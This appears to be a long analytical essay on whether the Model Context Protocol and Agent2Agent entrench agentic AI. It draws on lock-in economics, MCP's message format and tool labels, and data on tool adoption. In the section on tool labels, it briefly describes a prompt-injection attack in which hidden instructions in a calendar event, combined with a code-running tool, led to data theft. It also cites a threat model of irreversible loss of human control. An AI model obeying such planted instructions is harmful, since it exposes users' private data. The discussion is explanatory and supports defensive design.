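# Do the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent lock in AI agents, or make them easier to replace?

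## How a shared interface can lock a technology in or open it to rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to files, databases and other programs. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets AI agents from different makers pass work to each other. Both standards spread within months, and both companies have since handed them to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects.

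An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions on outside software. The leading AI companies are building agents, and other companies are adapting their software to work with them. Some researchers think a safer kind of AI is possible, one that answers questions and never acts. If they are right but the design takes another five or ten years to mature, it will arrive after much software has been built for agents. That software might shut the new design out, or it might help, because any program that follows a published standard can use it, and a newcomer could take over connections that other people paid for. Few authors have asked which is more likely, but economists have spent forty years studying much the same question about typewriters, railways and video recorders, and much of what they found applies here.

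### What makes a system an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the account of agency that best fits this question. It describes agents as observing their environment and acting in it to achieve goals, and it divides agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with complete paralysis has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it.

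Goal-directedness is the hard one to define, so their examples help. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not, but it acquires a preference if its makers give one class double weight. On this view, a language model trained only to predict human text has no goals either. Companies usually give it some afterwards by training it on instructions and human feedback.

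Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three ingredients to pose the dangers they fear, above all an irreversible loss of human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the risk. But agency can come from outside the model. Someone could repeatedly ask a harmless predictor what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and have an ordinary program carry out each answer. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends partly on the software around the model, which MCP standardizes.

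A non-agentic system answers questions or estimates probabilities without pursuing goals or acting on the world. Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, called Scientist AI. One component would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. They want scientists to use it for research, AI developers to build safer systems with it, and companies to use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm before an agent acts.

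### The arithmetic of connectors

Without a shared standard, every AI application needs its own connecting code for every outside tool, so M applications and N tools require M × N connectors. If everyone writes to one format, each application and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of M + N. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* gives Google Drive, Slack and Figma as examples of tools that once needed separate integrations, and compares MCP to USB-C, which replaced many different cables.

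GenAI Unplugged's *Why MCP Was Created* gives the example of three applications and three tools, where a shared standard reduces the number of connectors from nine to six. At that size the standard is hardly worth the trouble, and with two of each it saves nothing. The savings grow with scale, so twenty applications and 500 tools would need 10,000 connectors without the standard and 520 with it.

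Lock-in depends less on the total number of connectors than on how many the next entrant must build. A standard cuts the number that the twenty-first application needs to match its rivals from 500 to one, whether or not that application is an agent. This assumes that a connector is equally useful to every application that uses it, which may not be true. With the standard, all 520 connectors also depend on the same format, so anyone who wants to change the format has to consider the effect on 520 pieces of software.

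### Why users stay with what they have

Well before MCP, existing integrations drew software companies to established platforms. *MCP is making integration universally abundant* (chiefmartec, 2026) describes how, once a few platforms had many customers and integrations, startups had to connect to those first and often had no time or money left to connect to newer ones. The newer platforms therefore stayed short of integrations and, as a result, customers.

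This is a network effect, in which a product becomes worth more to each user as more people use it or build for it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several ways this happens. Each new telephone subscriber directly benefits the others, who can now call one more person. Computer buyers benefit each other indirectly, because more buyers lead to more software. A popular car is easier to service because more mechanics know the model. MCP resembles the computer, because more users lead to more connectors.

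In their model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own and v(y) is the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to reach size y. The extra value rises with y, but by less and less. If two products are incompatible, each has its own y. If they are compatible, their networks count as one, so even the smallest seller's customers get the value of the whole network.

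Because y is an expectation, a seller can come to dominate because buyers expect it to, and that expectation also lets it charge more. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to want it. Anthropic's publication of MCP fits this pattern, since OpenAI had a far larger chatbot audience at the time, but that doesn't prove why Anthropic published it.

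A switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to move from one system to another. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain that switching costs arise when a buyer wants today's purchase to work with their own earlier ones, while network effects arise when the buyer wants it to work with other people's. Either way, an established firm benefits from its installed base, meaning the software, skills and contracts already built around its product. Farrell and Klemperer add that lock-in is "seldom absolute".

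A user switches to a new system only if its standalone value plus the value of its connectors, minus the switching cost, exceeds the combined value of the old system and its connectors. Suppose each connector is worth 0.2 to the user. The numbers are invented, and the formula adapts Katz and Shapiro's model by adding a switching cost and assuming that each connector adds the same value.

| | Own worth | Connectors | Value of connectors | Switching cost | Total |
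|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Newcomer, no shared standard | 12 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Newcomer, shared standard | 12 | 50 | 10 | 1 | 21 |

The newcomer is the better product but still loses, 12 to 20. With all 50 connectors it wins, 21 to 20, because the connectors then cancel out and its lead of 2 in own worth exceeds the switching cost of 1. It needs at least 46 of the 50 connectors to come out ahead.

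The most famous account of how an old system gets its lead is about typewriters. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals were coming to market, some with a more sensible keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, could spell over 70 percent of English words. Touch typing arrived late in the decade, adapted from the start to Remington's QWERTY machine. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as an option.

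David attributes this to three conditions: the machine had to match the typist's training, the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread, and a typist who had learned one layout could not easily learn another. Manufacturers could adopt QWERTY more cheaply than trained typists could abandon it, so they fitted their machines to the typists. With MCP, tool owners look more like the typists, and a new AI system looks more like a typewriter, because it is a single product whose maker can fit it to whatever format the tools already use. If the likeness holds, a newcomer's best course is to follow the format, as rival typewriter makers did to stay in business.

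*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) argues more generally that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily efficient. Puffert's survey, *Path Dependence*, reproduces Arthur's numerical example. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B is worth 4. Every ten adoptions of A add 1 to its value, and every ten of B add 3. The two would be equal after 30 adoptions each, and after 90 each, B would be worth 31 and A 19. But adopters arrive one at a time and each chooses whichever is worth more at that moment, so they all choose A. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) argues that uncertainty about what others will do can also be enough to keep users on an old standard, even if they would all prefer the new one.

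### How common is harmful lock-in?

Lock-in to an inferior technology is rarer than these stories suggest, according to the economists Liebowitz and Margolis. In *The Fable of the Keys*, they reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard. Puffert reports that the studies they trusted gave Dvorak an advantage of two to six percent at most, too little to repay the cost of retraining.

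Liebowitz and Margolis make a more basic theoretical objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They point out that an early choice can persist and do no harm, or persist and turn out badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The market has failed only if someone could have known better and done something about it, and nobody did. In Arthur's example, an owner of technology B who saw the whole table could pay early adopters to join and earn the money back from later ones. For the bad outcome to survive, people must know enough to see the mistake and still pass up the profit from correcting it. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the videotape war of the 1970s, which is often cited as a case of an inferior technology winning. By their account, VHS and Betamax were technically almost identical, and VHS won because its larger cassette held a longer recording.

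Laboratory evidence also supports this. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran market experiments, published in 2009, to test whether people would stick with an inferior product and found no case in which they did, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls this style of argument circular, saying it amounts to the claim that markets cannot fail because markets would correct any failure. He also asks why the burden of proof should fall only on those who doubt that the outcome is near the best available. Puffert replies that adopters of a new technology usually lack the foresight that the critics' remedy requires, and he considers Britain's undersized coal wagons a strong example of real inefficiency. The dispute over the keyboard itself continues. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*,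 reports evidence that strongly supports David and Arthur on the keyboard's origins, while Galbraith and Kay (2025) count its supposed inefficiency as a misconception. Both could be right, since a layout can become standard by accident and still be about as good as the others.

The critics seem to be right that people rarely get stuck with something clearly worse, since there are few proven examples. But their remedy relies on an owner who can subsidize early users and recover the money from later ones. It fits AI standards less well than videotape because nobody owns an open standard in that way. The developer of a non-agentic system could subsidize early users itself, if it had the money and expected to recover it.

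If Bengio and colleagues are right about agents, a loss of control would harm everyone, including people who never bought one. A company choosing between an agent and a safer predictor has little reason to consider that harm. The newcomer's score of 12 in the table counts only the benefit to the user. A safer system might be far better for the world but score only 9, and then no number of connectors would get it adopted. This problem would exist without any standard, but an installed base of agent software adds to it.

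### The hourglass

Network engineers draw the internet as an hourglass to show what a successful standard does to the technologies around it. The wide top holds applications such as email, the web and video calls, and the wide bottom holds physical links such as copper, fiber and radio. The narrow middle is a single layer, the Internet Protocol, which everything above and below uses. Someone who writes a new application has to know only that layer, so the people who write applications and the people who lay new kinds of cable don't need to consult each other.

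A shared interface rarely changes, because everyone who uses it has to adapt at the same time. In the 1990s, when engineers could see that internet addresses would run out, they specified IPv6 to succeed IPv4. Three decades later, IPv4 still carries a large share of internet traffic.

The consultancy EY (2026) calls MCP a candidate to become the whole agent industry's equivalent of TCP/IP, the internet's core protocols, and expects closed alternatives to find it hard to challenge. The history of railways suggests that an entrenched standard need not protect the technology that first used it. The British engineer George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from primitive coal tramways near Newcastle. Puffert recounts that tracks of this width, first used for horse-drawn carts, now carry passenger trains at 300 kilometers an hour. Engineers have mostly favored a broader gauge, so keeping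 the old one had a drawback, but it did not stop locomotives from replacing horses.

The argument depends on the narrow layer being general enough to suit whatever is built on it. An Internet Protocol packet can carry any kind of data. If every message in a format assumed a goal, a plan and permission to act, the format would be a poorer fit for a system that has none of these, even if its specification were open. MCP and A2A could differ a good deal in how much they assume.

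### Format, supplier and design

"Lock-in" can refer to three difficulties, and each can occur without the others. Format lock-in means the standard's own messages and rules are hard to change. Supplier lock-in means it is hard to leave one company's model or product. Design lock-in means it is hard to replace agents, whoever supplies them, with a different kind of system.

QWERTY is one of history's strongest cases of format lock-in, but the shared keyboard also weakened Remington's hold on its customers. Once every maker offered it, an office could buy typewriters from any of them and keep its typists. The mechanism under the keys also changed completely, from swinging typebars to IBM's "golf ball" to the personal computer. Economists who argue over QWERTY are debating the format, and have said little about whether anyone had trouble replacing the supplier or the machine.

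A shared standard tends to make customers less dependent on a supplier, since they can keep the connectors and change the model behind them, but it also makes the format harder to change as more people come to depend on it. Farrell and Klemperer think this trade is usually a good one. They conclude that firms probably seek incompatibility too often and that public policy should lean toward compatibility. A format is not badly locked in if its maintainers can make a change that breaks old software and users follow within a reasonable time. Similarly, a company is not badly locked in to its supplier if it can swap one model for another over a weekend.

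Design lock-in is harder to judge, and an open format with interchangeable suppliers does not rule it out. Suppose the newcomer in the table is a non-agentic predictor, and 20 of the 50 connectors are for taking actions, such as sending an email, moving money or deleting a file. The predictor complies with the standard and can connect to all 50, but it can use only the 30 that supply information. Its total is 12 + 6 − 1 = 17, below the agent's 20, so the user stays with the agent. If the predictor drew more from each source of information than an agent does, so that each connector was worth 0.3 instead of 0.2, it would tie at 20. If connectors were still worth 0.2 but only four of the 50 were for taking actions, the predictor would win by 0.2 points.

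## The Model Context Protocol: what it requires of each side

MCP's maintainers released the current version of its specification on July 28, 2026. It lists the messages each program must understand and the features each may leave out, so anyone can check how much of the specification assumes an agent.

Three kinds of program take part in an exchange. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop. The server is a program that offers tools or data, such as one for a calendar, a database or a shop. The client is a connector inside the host. Each client connects to exactly one server, so a host that uses six servers runs six clients. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives most of the work to the host, which keeps the conversation, asks the user for permission and passes each server only what that server needs. The maintainers want servers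 to be very easy to build, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation.

### One exchange, message by message

Suppose a server offers weather forecasts. The client sends it a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of its tools, which are named functions that other programs can call. Each has a plain-language description and an input schema, which sets out the information the tool needs. The schema for a forecast might require one piece of text, the name of a city. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows the server to add an output schema, which describes the form of the result.

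To get a forecast, the client then sends a `tools/call` request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_forecast",
    "arguments": { "city": "Oslo" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The first field gives the version of JSON-RPC, an older general-purpose format in which one program asks another to run a function. The client picks the `id`, and the server copies it into the reply so that the client can match the two. The `method` is the kind of request. Under `params`, `name` identifies the tool and `arguments` holds the inputs, which must fit the schema. `_meta` holds two fields that the base protocol page, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), requires on every request: the protocol version and the optional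 features the client supports (none in this case). Because the July revision removed sessions, the server can't rely on anything the client sent earlier.

The reply repeats the `id` and contains a result. A `resultType` of "complete" means the server has finished. The `content` is a list of text, images or sound, here perhaps a sentence about rain in Oslo. If the tool has an output schema, the reply also includes the facts as labeled data, such as a temperature of 11, which ordinary software can read more easily than a sentence. The `isError` field shows whether the tool failed.

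The call has no field for a goal, a plan or a reason. The server also cannot reliably determine who or what chose the tool. A client should normally give its name and version, but the protocol does not verify them, and its rules discourage servers from changing their behavior based on them. MCP is as general as the Internet Protocol in this respect, because the message about Oslo would be identical whether a language model, a person or a timer had produced it.

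### Tools, resources and prompts

A server can offer tools, resources and prompts, and the maintainers intend each to have a different controller. The table follows their server features page, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026).

| Feature | What the server offers | Intended controller | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Functions to run | The model | Writing a file |
| Resources | Data to read | The host application | The contents of a file |
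| Prompts | Ready-made instructions | The user | A menu command |

A resource is a piece of data with an address. The client can list the available resources, read one by its address, and subscribe to changes in the data. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) lets the host application decide how to use them. The application might let the user pick files from a list, or include files automatically by its own rule. Reading a file changes nothing outside the AI system, and the model doesn't have to choose anything, so resources require no agency. A predictor that only needs evidence could use them unchanged.

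A predictor that used only resources would miss a lot of evidence that comes through tools. For example, it would not receive weather data from the specification's standard example of a tool, a weather lookup that only reads.

In MCP, a prompt is an instruction that the server supplies in advance, such as a request to review code, with a blank for the code. The user typically picks it from a menu or types a short command. According to Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2026), the user controls when to use a prompt and the server controls its wording. Prompts need a system that follows instructions in ordinary language, and many systems do that without taking actions. Prompts would be of little use to a system that takes in a statement and returns only its probability.

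The specification reads most like a standard for agents where it describes tools. The maintainers call tools "model-controlled", meaning that a language model can find and call them automatically, based on its understanding of the context and the user's request. They add that "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model", and that developers are free to offer tools in whatever way suits them. Both statements were already in the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024). An introductory page from the Model Context Protocol project likewise lets applications decide how to use language models. "Model-controlled" therefore describes what the designers expected rather than what the protocol requires.

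Each tool gives a system another affordance, in Bengio and colleagues' terms, but some tools add more agency than others. A forecast lookup adds very little, because checking the weather doesn't change it. A tool that moves money adds a good deal, even if its request has exactly the same fields.

### When the server asks for something back

If a server needs more input to finish a call, it replies with a `resultType` of "input_required" and a list of what it needs. The client then sends the original request again with the answers attached.

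In elicitation, the server asks the user for input. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two ways to do this. The client can show a short form with simple fields, such as text, numbers or a choice from a list. For passwords and payment details, the server has to send the user to a web page instead, so that these never pass through the client. The user can accept, decline or close the window. In the July release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), the database company Supabase says its tools could confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it, and check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

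Elicitation lets a person make a decision instead of the model. It works well when a user is present, but rather badly for an agent that runs unattended. A client with no user can leave the feature out, and the server must not then send it any forms. If the server can't do the job without a form, it returns an error that names the missing feature.

Sampling lets a server use the client's model. Suppose a server has found forty customer complaints and has to summarize them, but has no model of its own. It sends the text to the client with an instruction, and the client passes both to a model and returns the summary. The server can state a preference for a cheap or fast model, but the client chooses which one to use.

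Sampling is the part of the core protocol that the maintainers connect most directly with agency. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) presents it as a way for servers to "implement agentic behaviors". A server can send a list of tools along with its question. If the model asks to use one, the server runs it and sends the result back with a new request. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the server stops it.

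The model in this cycle only responds to the latest request, and the server's program supplies the persistence. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same arrangement in explaining how ordinary software could turn a harmless predictor into part of an agent. A non-agentic model that accepted sampling requests could end up supplying the reasoning for somebody else's agent without its maker knowing. The maker can avoid this by leaving out sampling, which the protocol makes optional. The problem should also shrink over time, because the maintainers have deprecated sampling, and the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* guide now tells server developers to call a model provider directly.

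### Clients with no agent in them

The specification requires every client to support the message format, the version rules and the basic request and reply patterns. Everything else is optional, and none of the required parts involves a model.

Model Context Protocol's *Build your first client*, a tutorial for programmers, shows how little a client needs. Its program starts a weather server, prints a list of the server's tools, requests the active weather alerts in California, prints the answer and stops. This is a complete client, and the tutorial notes that "Nothing on this page calls a model." The project also publishes a client that sends one request from the command line and exits. Model Context Protocol's *CLI client* recommends it for automated software tests, where a script might check that a server still offers a particular tool.

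The documentation for mcp-use, an open-source framework for MCP, recommends calling tools directly when the programmer already knows which tool to call and with what inputs. It adds that tools relying on sampling won't work this way, because they need a model on the client's side.

A person can also choose which tool to call. The Inspector, a testing program from the Model Context Protocol project, turns each tool's input schema into a form. The user reads the tool's description, types in an input such as a city, presses a button and sees the result. The server receives the same kind of request it would get from an agent.

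Both a question-answering model and an agent need a host. Suppose someone asks how likely a flood is in Sacramento this week. The host could follow a fixed rule to call the weather-alert tool for California, put the alerts next to the question and ask the model for a probability. The host doesn't give the model a list of tools, and the model can't request another call. The protocol allows this, and the weather server needs no changes.

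A less rigid host could give the model a little agency by letting it choose which tool to consult. But if every listed tool is read-only, the model's range of possible actions stays narrow.

### Labels for tools that read, change or destroy

To let a model read but not act, a host must distinguish perception tools, which only read, from action tools, which change something outside the AI system. MCP has had labels for this, called annotations, since March 2025. A post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains four of them and what a client should assume when a server leaves one out.

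| Label | Question it answers | Assumption if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

Hosts mostly use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent picks a tool that deletes them, the host can show the user the files first. It might let a read-only tool run without asking.

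MCP uses the word "hint" because servers label their own tools and the protocol cannot check the labels. A server could label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised the problem when the labels were still a proposal, asking how a client could use a flag it can't trust. As a compromise, the maintainers decided that clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, such as one a company runs for its own staff, and that each client can choose how much weight to give them. The reference page for C# programmers, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, says more bluntly that clients should never base a decision about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server. According to the blog post, most clients in practice trust any server that the user chose to install.

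These labels are the closest thing in MCP to a switch between agents and systems that only read. A host could offer its model only the tools labeled read-only by servers it trusts. But many servers ship without labels, and MCP's cautious defaults put a predictor at a disadvantage, because even an unlabeled forecast lookup is treated as a tool that might destroy something. In the invented example from the previous section, the predictor could use 30 of the 50 connectors and scored 17 against the agent's 20. If only half of those 30 had labels, a predictor restricted to labeled tools could use 15 and would score 14.

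The labels could become more useful. As of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by label, although GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 percent of users turn on, does something similar. The maintainers have set up an interest group to work on the labels, and its charter lists six proposals for changing them.

Permissions are a firmer barrier. A server may show different tools to callers with different permissions, and the specification requires servers to control access properly. The owner of a database could therefore give a predictor a read-only credential, and the server would refuse any other operation. This works even if every label is missing, but each owner has to set it up.

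A tool accurately labelled read-only can still be unsafe in combination with other tools. The programmer Simon Willison has warned that an AI system becomes vulnerable to data theft when it can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Researchers demonstrated such an attack using a calendar event with hidden instructions in its description and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. Read-only tools can meet the first two of Willison's conditions. A predictor without action tools would be harder to exploit because it has fewer ways to send information out, though even a web search sends out its query.

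### What the rule about human refusal obliges

According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) page on tools, a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. MCP follows an internet engineering convention in which MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. In a draft overview from the MCP project, these words have that force only when they appear in capitals. The same overview states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but because "must" is in lower case, this isn't an absolute requirement by the overview's own definition. According to the overview, MCP also can't enforce principles of this kind at the protocol level.

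A host that runs every call without asking anyone can therefore still comply, if its developer has considered the recommendation and has a reason not to follow it. A host that follows the recommendation must let someone refuse calls, but it doesn't need someone to approve every call. Separate recommendations cover confirmation prompts and showing the user a tool's inputs before the call. The server can't check whether the host does any of this.

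Elicitation has stricter rules than tool calls. Clients MUST make clear which server is requesting information and MUST offer clear ways to decline or cancel. As written, the rules therefore protect users more firmly when a form requests an email address than when a tool call deletes a folder.

The blog post on labels describes two groups of MCP users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as a hindrance and prefer sandboxing, or running the agent in an isolated environment where mistakes do less damage. Large companies want more labels than MCP has. If the maintainers changed SHOULD to MUST in the rule on human involvement, unattended agents and scripts on a timer would violate the standard. A person filling in the Inspector's form would already comply, because that person is the human the rule requires.

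### Who the descriptions are for

The rules allow almost any client, but people who build servers usually have in mind one that uses a language model. The beginner's guide from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project describes tools as functions that "your LLM can actively call", and leaves the model to decide when. The draft overview defines hosts as "LLM applications". In the project's tutorial *Build an MCP client*, programmers build a chatbot. The software library for Dart, a programming language from Google, includes an example client that calls a tool directly, but according to a comment in the code, a language model would normally call the tools as it sees fit. In the July release announcement, the maintainers describe MCP as a foundation for "agentic workflows".

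Some of the protocol's technical details also suit language models. Servers should list their tools in a consistent order, partly because this makes the models cheaper to run. When a tool fails, the error should explain the problem in words, for instance that a departure date has to be in the future, so that the model can correct the mistake and try again. Each tool's name, description and input schema match what model providers already expect, so a host can pass them to a model unchanged.

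Most of these conventions favor systems that read ordinary language, whether agents or not, over plain scripts. The connector count in the previous section assumed that an application which supports MCP can use all 500 tools. A script needs only one connector to reach them, but its programmer still has to learn what each tool does and write separate code for it. If a server's owner renames a tool, the script breaks, while a language model reads the new description and keeps working. Owners who expect only language models to use their tools have little reason to keep the names stable. A non-agentic language model can read the descriptions as well as an agent can, so it keeps most of the benefit for any tool that only supplies information.

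Agents have a clearer advantage when a job takes several calls. The page on tools gives the example of a shop where one tool creates a basket and returns its reference number, which a second tool needs to add an item. The model is responsible for carrying the number from one call to the next, and the page recommends that servers report an expired basket in a way that lets the model create a new one. The same pattern covers an open browser window, which a predictor might well need for reading a website. A programmer could write ordinary software to carry the reference number for that particular server, whereas an agent can work out the sequence from the tools' descriptions.

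Granados (2026) argues for agents in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now houses MCP. He argues that a model without tools suggests a list of steps and leaves the user to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email. Any system that never acts leaves this work to people, or to software that people have to write. Granados also complains that a model without tools can't see what is happening and fills the gaps with guesses, which can waste hours of the user's time. Tools that let the model observe but not act would fix this second problem.

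## What has been built on MCP: adoption and the shift towards tools that act

Anthropic released MCP on November 25, 2024. Its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, was mostly about giving models better information, and described them as trapped behind "information silos". Most of the servers published with it connect to sources of information such as Google Drive, GitHub and Postgres databases. But the Puppeteer server controls a web browser, and the payments company Block already planned to use MCP to build agents.

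OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all announced support within six months of MCP's release. On March 26, 2025, OpenAI added MCP to its kit for building agents and promised it for the ChatGPT desktop app (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Google followed in April. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said MCP was "rapidly becoming an open standard for the AI agentic era", according to Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK*. On May 19, Microsoft (2025) announced support in GitHub, Windows 11 and several of its products for building agents. It also joined MCP's steering committee and described its vision of an "open agentic web", in which agents make decisions and perform tasks for people and companies.

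Two days later, OpenAI let developers connect its models to any MCP server on the public internet. In the example in OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025), a user asks for a pack of toner pads, and the model puts them in the cart and returns a link to the checkout.

In December 2025, the month MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google began running MCP servers for its own services. *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services* (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025) introduced four. The servers for Google Maps and BigQuery, a data-analysis service, mostly supply information, while those for Compute Engine and Kubernetes Engine let agents set up, resize and repair computing infrastructure. Google Cloud now offers more than 50 such servers.

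Bachman and Berenberg's example agent looks for a good place to open a shop, using BigQuery to forecast revenue from sales data and Maps to find complementary businesses and check delivery routes. It takes no actions, and a non-agentic system could do the same job if its host made the same queries. Companies often use the word "agent" for systems that only need to read data, so we can't tell from the spread of MCP under that name how much agents act.

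### 700 million downloads a month

The usual measure of MCP's growth is downloads of its official developer kits, the code libraries that programmers use to write clients and servers. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that monthly downloads rose from almost nothing at launch to more than 90 million in November 2025 and more than 700 million in the 30 days to November 23, 2026. Of the 5 billion downloads so far, more than 4.5 billion came in the past year.

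Two announcements from July 28, 2026, fall between those points. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives more than 400 million downloads a month, four times the level at the start of the year, while Model Context Protocol's announcement gives close to half a billion. The counts don't all cover the same kits: the half-billion figure is for the four best-supported ones, including the one for the programming language Go, while the November count leaves out Go and includes Rust and Ruby. This difference could shift the totals a little but can't explain a nearly eightfold rise in a year.

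Most of these downloads probably don't represent a new user. Software teams test their programs automatically, often on a clean machine that downloads every library again. A team that makes 20 changes a day and tests each one this way could download the kit 440 times in a month of 22 working days, even if nobody outside the team uses the program. Installing a finished server also usually downloads the kit it was built with.

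Downloads can also understate use. A company can download a server once and call it a million times, and someone who connects to a server on the internet downloads nothing. Anthropic's directory lists more than 950 servers, which millions of people use every day through Claude, often without installing anything.

Tool calls are a better measure, though few companies publish the counts. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, and more than doubled in August alone. OpenAI was expanding access to MCP at the time, which accounts for some of the increase. One request can also produce several calls. A user who wants help preparing for a meeting might set off calls that read from a calendar, Slack, an email account and Google Drive.

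The email service Resend passed a million calls in a month that summer. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, says in the July release announcement that agents now make nearly 20 percent of its interactive queries. That is a large share for an established product, and monitoring queries normally only look up information.

### Sorting 177,436 tools

None of these totals separates tools that read from tools that act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, makes this distinction for public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

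Stein searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, GitHub's equivalent of a like. He added servers from Smithery, a large registry, and used two well-known lists to check that he hadn't missed any prominent servers. This produced 73,338 candidates. He then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers that clearly described their tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

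The same model put each tool into one of three classes, based on the tool's name, description and inputs, and a summary of its server. To estimate use, Stein collected monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code. He could match these to 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools, about a fifth of the servers and a quarter of the tools. The last two columns give results for the whole period.

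| Class | What the tool does | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads or retrieves data | Fetching database records | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Analyzes or plans | Calculating statistics | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Changes something outside the AI system | Executing a trade | 36.0% | 64.8% |

About half of the tools people had built on MCP only read information, but tools that take action rose from 27 percent of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. For servers published by registered companies such as PayPal, Google and GitHub, their share rose more steeply, from 21 to 71 percent.

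Early growth in action tools came mainly from tools for particular programs, such as a calendar. Later, general tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer had the most downloads. General-purpose tools, which Stein defines as tools that work in an open environment such as the web, grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads. Action tools made up 94 percent of general-purpose downloads. Perception tools were mostly narrow, such as a lookup in one company's database.

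Software and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service came next, with 18 percent of tools but only 5 percent of server downloads. Half of the downloads that Stein could trace to a country came from the United States.

Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as computer administration. Stein judged the stakes by matching tools to occupations in a US government database, which includes a survey of how much workers' decisions affect other people and their employer. The main exception was finance, where the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Tools for other high-stakes occupations tend to cover the safer parts of the job. For example, a medical server might process images but not authorize prescriptions.

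AI systems also helped write more of the servers. Stein found signs of AI help in 6 percent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026. He looked for traces that coding agents leave in a project's history, such as a credit as co-author. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the main tool used in 69 percent of the AI-assisted servers. The method doesn't detect code that a programmer copied from a chatbot, and it probably misses a lot of AI help. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector classified 85 of the introductory documents as AI-written, but Stein's method had found AI help in only 24 of those 85 projects.

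Switching costs depend on how much work it would take to rebuild the existing connectors. If an AI system can write most of a connector, the code already written gives early entrants less protection from competitors. A company with a new kind of AI could use today's coding agents to write the connectors it lacks.

### How far to trust the rise in action tools

Stein checked the model's classifications against those of 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning, who each labeled 100 items. They agreed with the model 81 percent of the time on whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts. The score after correcting for chance agreement was 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough for a trend this large, because random errors would make the percentages less accurate but would not produce a steady rise. The labels for type of work were less reliable, with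 78 percent agreement and a corrected score of 0.32, so the 90 percent figure for software is only a rough guide.

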